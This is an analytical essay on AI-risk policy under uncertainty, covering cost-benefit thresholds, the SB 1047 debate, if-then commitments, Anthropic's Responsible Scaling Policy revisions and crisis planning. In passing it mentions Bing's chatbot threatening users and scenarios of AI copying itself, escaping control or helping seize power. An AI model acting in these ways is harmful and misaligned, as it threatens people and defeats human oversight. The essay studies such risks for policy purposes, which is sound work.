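The threshold also depends on whether anyone can limit the harm once it begins. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of AI that is good at fraud. The first incidents might lead banks to spend more on detecting fraud, which would prevent most of the later losses. If the officials could wait for the first blackout, spend the $2 billion then and still prevent $4 billion of harm, they should act early only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the harm is irreversible, waiting for the first incident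 saves nothing and the threshold stays at 0.4. Some measures, such as going to war, are also irreversible.

Cheap measures need little evidence. A measure that costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worth taking if *p* is above 5%. Officials who put *p* at 20% should just take it. Even a perfect test could save them only $40 million on average, because there is an 80% chance that the $50 million would be wasted.

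In real cases *H* is often the most uncertain number. If the harm could be anywhere from $4 billion to $50 billion, the threshold for a $2 billion measure ranges from 50% down to 4%. The officials may then learn more by studying the power grid than by testing the AI again.

### The one percent doctrine and the demand for proof

In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, who named a 2006 book after the remark, Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance of this, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

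Cheney was right that a 1% chance can justify a great deal. If a nuclear explosion in a city would do $1 trillion of damage, a government should pay up to $10 billion to remove a 1% chance of one. But if the explosion were certain, the government should pay up to $1 trillion to prevent it, so treating a 1% chance as a certainty would let it spend up to a hundred times too much. The doctrine also doesn't help a government choose among the many dangers that have a 1% chance of being real, or decide whether to take a measure that itself has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

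It also makes most evidence irrelevant. The officials in the power company example would buy the controls whether the test moved the probability to 67% or 5%. Anyone who applied the doctrine to Iraq in early 2003 could have ignored hundreds of empty sites, as long as a small chance of hidden weapons remained.

People who demand proof before acting make the opposite mistake. If the officials insisted on being 95% sure, they would not act on the positive test, or even on a second one from an independent team, which would make them 94% sure. They would be right to wait for a third only if the controls cost almost as much as the harm they prevent.

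Some critics of AI regulation set an even stricter standard and want evidence that the harm has already happened. Transformer objected that we should hope never to have such evidence about a catastrophe. But waiting is often sensible when harms are small, frequent and easy to repair, because the early cases do little damage and show what kind of rule would help.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

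In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes some of the objections. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

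Days before the veto, 17 researchers published a more careful version of this view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also asked for more transparency from developers, an early warning system, and a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses.

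How much evidence a measure needs depends on both its cost and the harm it would prevent. A costly measure needs more evidence than a cheap one that prevents the same harm. But a $2 billion measure that would prevent $100 billion of harm is worth taking if the harm has just over a 2% chance of happening otherwise, which few people would call a high standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. And industries, most famously tobacco, have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

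The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, which tobacco companies denied. For some AI risks, nobody has comparable evidence. Knowing that the evidence is biased is also not enough to decide which way to correct for it, because a company may hide a danger or exaggerate what its product can do.

The strongest part of the reply is its distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, developers have a reason not to look for dangers,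 and lawyers commonly advise companies against putting known dangers in writing, because the documents could hurt them in court.

A process rule is like the test in the power company example, which can be worth buying even when the controls are not. Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United States and Britain had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary registration "practically negligible". That is fair, but independent assessments cost more because they take specialists' time. A rule produces useful evidence only if somebody competent reads the reports.

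On this point the two sides are closer than their papers' titles imply. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested a registry of capable models, though they wanted more study of whom to include. Casper and colleagues found the rest of the program too vague to act on. They also noted that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not list.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats an international scientific report's warning about an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is robust evidence about AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but the evidence about risks from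 future capabilities still comes from modeling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Requiring the same standard of proof for every AI risk would therefore mostly hold back action on the newest ones.

### Promising in advance

If-then commitments were meant to get around this dispute. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can agree on what a developer should do if it appears. The first group expects the safeguards to come soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than testing.

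His main example is an AI that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. The "if", which he calls a *tripwire*, is that the AI's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests a chance above 10% for a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should not release or even keep the model.

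The ideal test would give people like this the model and count how many succeed, but nobody can do that safely. Karnofsky therefore describes several substitutes. Researchers could use a harmless germ, or have a human expert play a future AI over a chat program to learn where advice helps most. The easiest substitute is a quiz, which is informative mainly when a model does badly.

In his second paper, published that December, Karnofsky turned to where the tripwires should be. Companies had published some without explaining how they chose them. He proposed that a tripwire should meet five conditions:

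1. It is connected to a plausible way of causing harm.
2. The safeguards are difficult, since developers can take easy ones as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible.
3. Without safeguards, the possible damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
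5. The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, safeguards should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. This decision rule is worked out before anyone knows whether the capability exists, and the condition "if a model has the capability" doesn't specify how sure the developer must be. Karnofsky recognized part of this problem. He expected that it would probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and suggested acting when tests showed that a model was getting close. If a model passed a limit eval, he thought developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it had the capability. These suggestions didn't settle what to do if the easy tests were no longer reassuring and the hard ones took too long.

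### Stricter safeguards for a model that might not need them

Anthropic adopted the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised stricter levels for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months.

In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy so that testers could no longer rely on a fixed set of tests. They had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the stricter safeguards applied.

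In May 2025, after the small trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Programs called classifiers monitored prompts and answers and blocked those that could help with a weapon. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the very large files that hold the model's weights.

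The decision is easy to defend with the rule. Anthropic described the extra computing required as moderate, and the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. Those drawbacks were small compared with a possible catastrophe, so even a small probability of one was enough to justify acting. Preparation also made the safeguards easier to adopt. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them while its best model still did not need them.

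Justifying a much more expensive safeguard would have required better evidence, which did not arrive. The laboratory trial with novices that summer was too small to settle the matter. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were released before the results were available.

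### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

That same month, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version listed the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if they weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

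The company now has to publish a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals. It also has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic's reasons were that the ambiguous evidence made a weak case for action by others, that the American government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND study, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

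Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added a more candid reason in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, which could have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

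Any commitment has a serious flaw if the company that makes it also runs the test. The more a positive result would hurt the company, the more tempting it is to read ambiguous evidence as negative. One remedy is to make a positive result hurt less. Another is to have somebody else run the test, which would leave the commitment intact.

The argument about competitors is also sound for a single company. If rivals would soon build the same thing, a pause by one company might prevent only a tenth of the harm that a pause by all of them would. *H* then falls by a factor of ten, and the probability needed to justify the pause rises tenfold. But every company can make the same argument, so none pauses, even if they would all prefer a general pause to none.

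The new policy's conditional promises are meant to address this. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It does not promise to delay when a less careful rival is close behind. That is probably the most likely situation, since Karnofsky's post describes some companies not far behind the leaders that would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

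### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

Critics had complained about the policy well before the third version. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped its 2023 promise that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete noted that the original promise had also covered tests to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds.

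Anthropic had recorded this change in March 2025 and explained it by saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The timing of another change looks worse. On May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It said a biological attack was more likely to come from many people getting around a model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but Karnofsky has since written that protecting the weights against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. An outsider can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

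Not every change weakened the policy. The October 2024 revision put the burden of proof on the testers and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it also demoted a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic logs the changes publicly. It had revised the third version four times by July 8, 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

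Small changes in wording can matter a great deal near a threshold. Version 3.0 set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers' productivity would probably double first, because progress also depends on computing power. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If METR's baseline is comparable, that would put the company just short of the clarified threshold, and possibly past one based on researchers' productivity.

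Developers should be able to correct a badly chosen threshold. The researchers who ran the 2025 laboratory trial with novices lowered a pass mark before learning which participants had used AI. A developer could follow the same principle by applying a new threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test. If it needed an exception, an outside body could decide whether to grant one.

### Measures that pay off either way

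Some measures are useful even if the feared capability never appears. If such a measure brings a benefit *B* in that case, it is worth taking when

*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *C*

If the hand-operated controls would also help after storms, and that benefit is worth $1.5 billion if AI can't cause blackouts, the threshold falls from 40% to about 14%. If the benefit after storms were more than $2 billion, the officials could buy the controls without knowing anything about AI. The early switch to new encryption is a real example, since organizations had to make the change anyway and a false alarm would have cost them only the expense of hurrying it.

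Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, look for government preparations that would help in many different crises. The capabilities in the title are those of governments, not AI systems. They argue that predicting which AI crisis will come is very hard, but working out what a government would have to be able to do in a given crisis is fairly easy. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to detect it, and some agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down.

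They chose four kinds of crisis: AI escaping human control, AI helping a small group seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied each kind using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, to avoid imagining the same crisis repeatedly. American emergency planners had earlier drawn up 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so their list of preparations was skewed toward terrorism.

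The researchers then asked, for each scenario, whether each government capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on a three-point scale. Under their "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for every scenario in which it is relevant, at least moderately effective, and free of severe side effects.

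Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%. All but one of the rated capabilities would usually take too long to improvise.

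These results are very preliminary. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, with no more than two ratings for each, and they say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. They also count every scenario equally, which is an unstated judgment about which crises matter. Every scenario is a crisis, so a capability could score perfectly and still waste money if no crisis came, which makes "no-regret" too strong a name for anything expensive.

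The case for acting before one is sure is stronger for the main recommendations, because they take little time or effort. Governments should decide now which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis, and check whether they have working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. In the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to build such networks during the emergency. A government could name the lead agencies in a few meetings, then run an exercise to find out whether any of them has the authority to switch off a data center.
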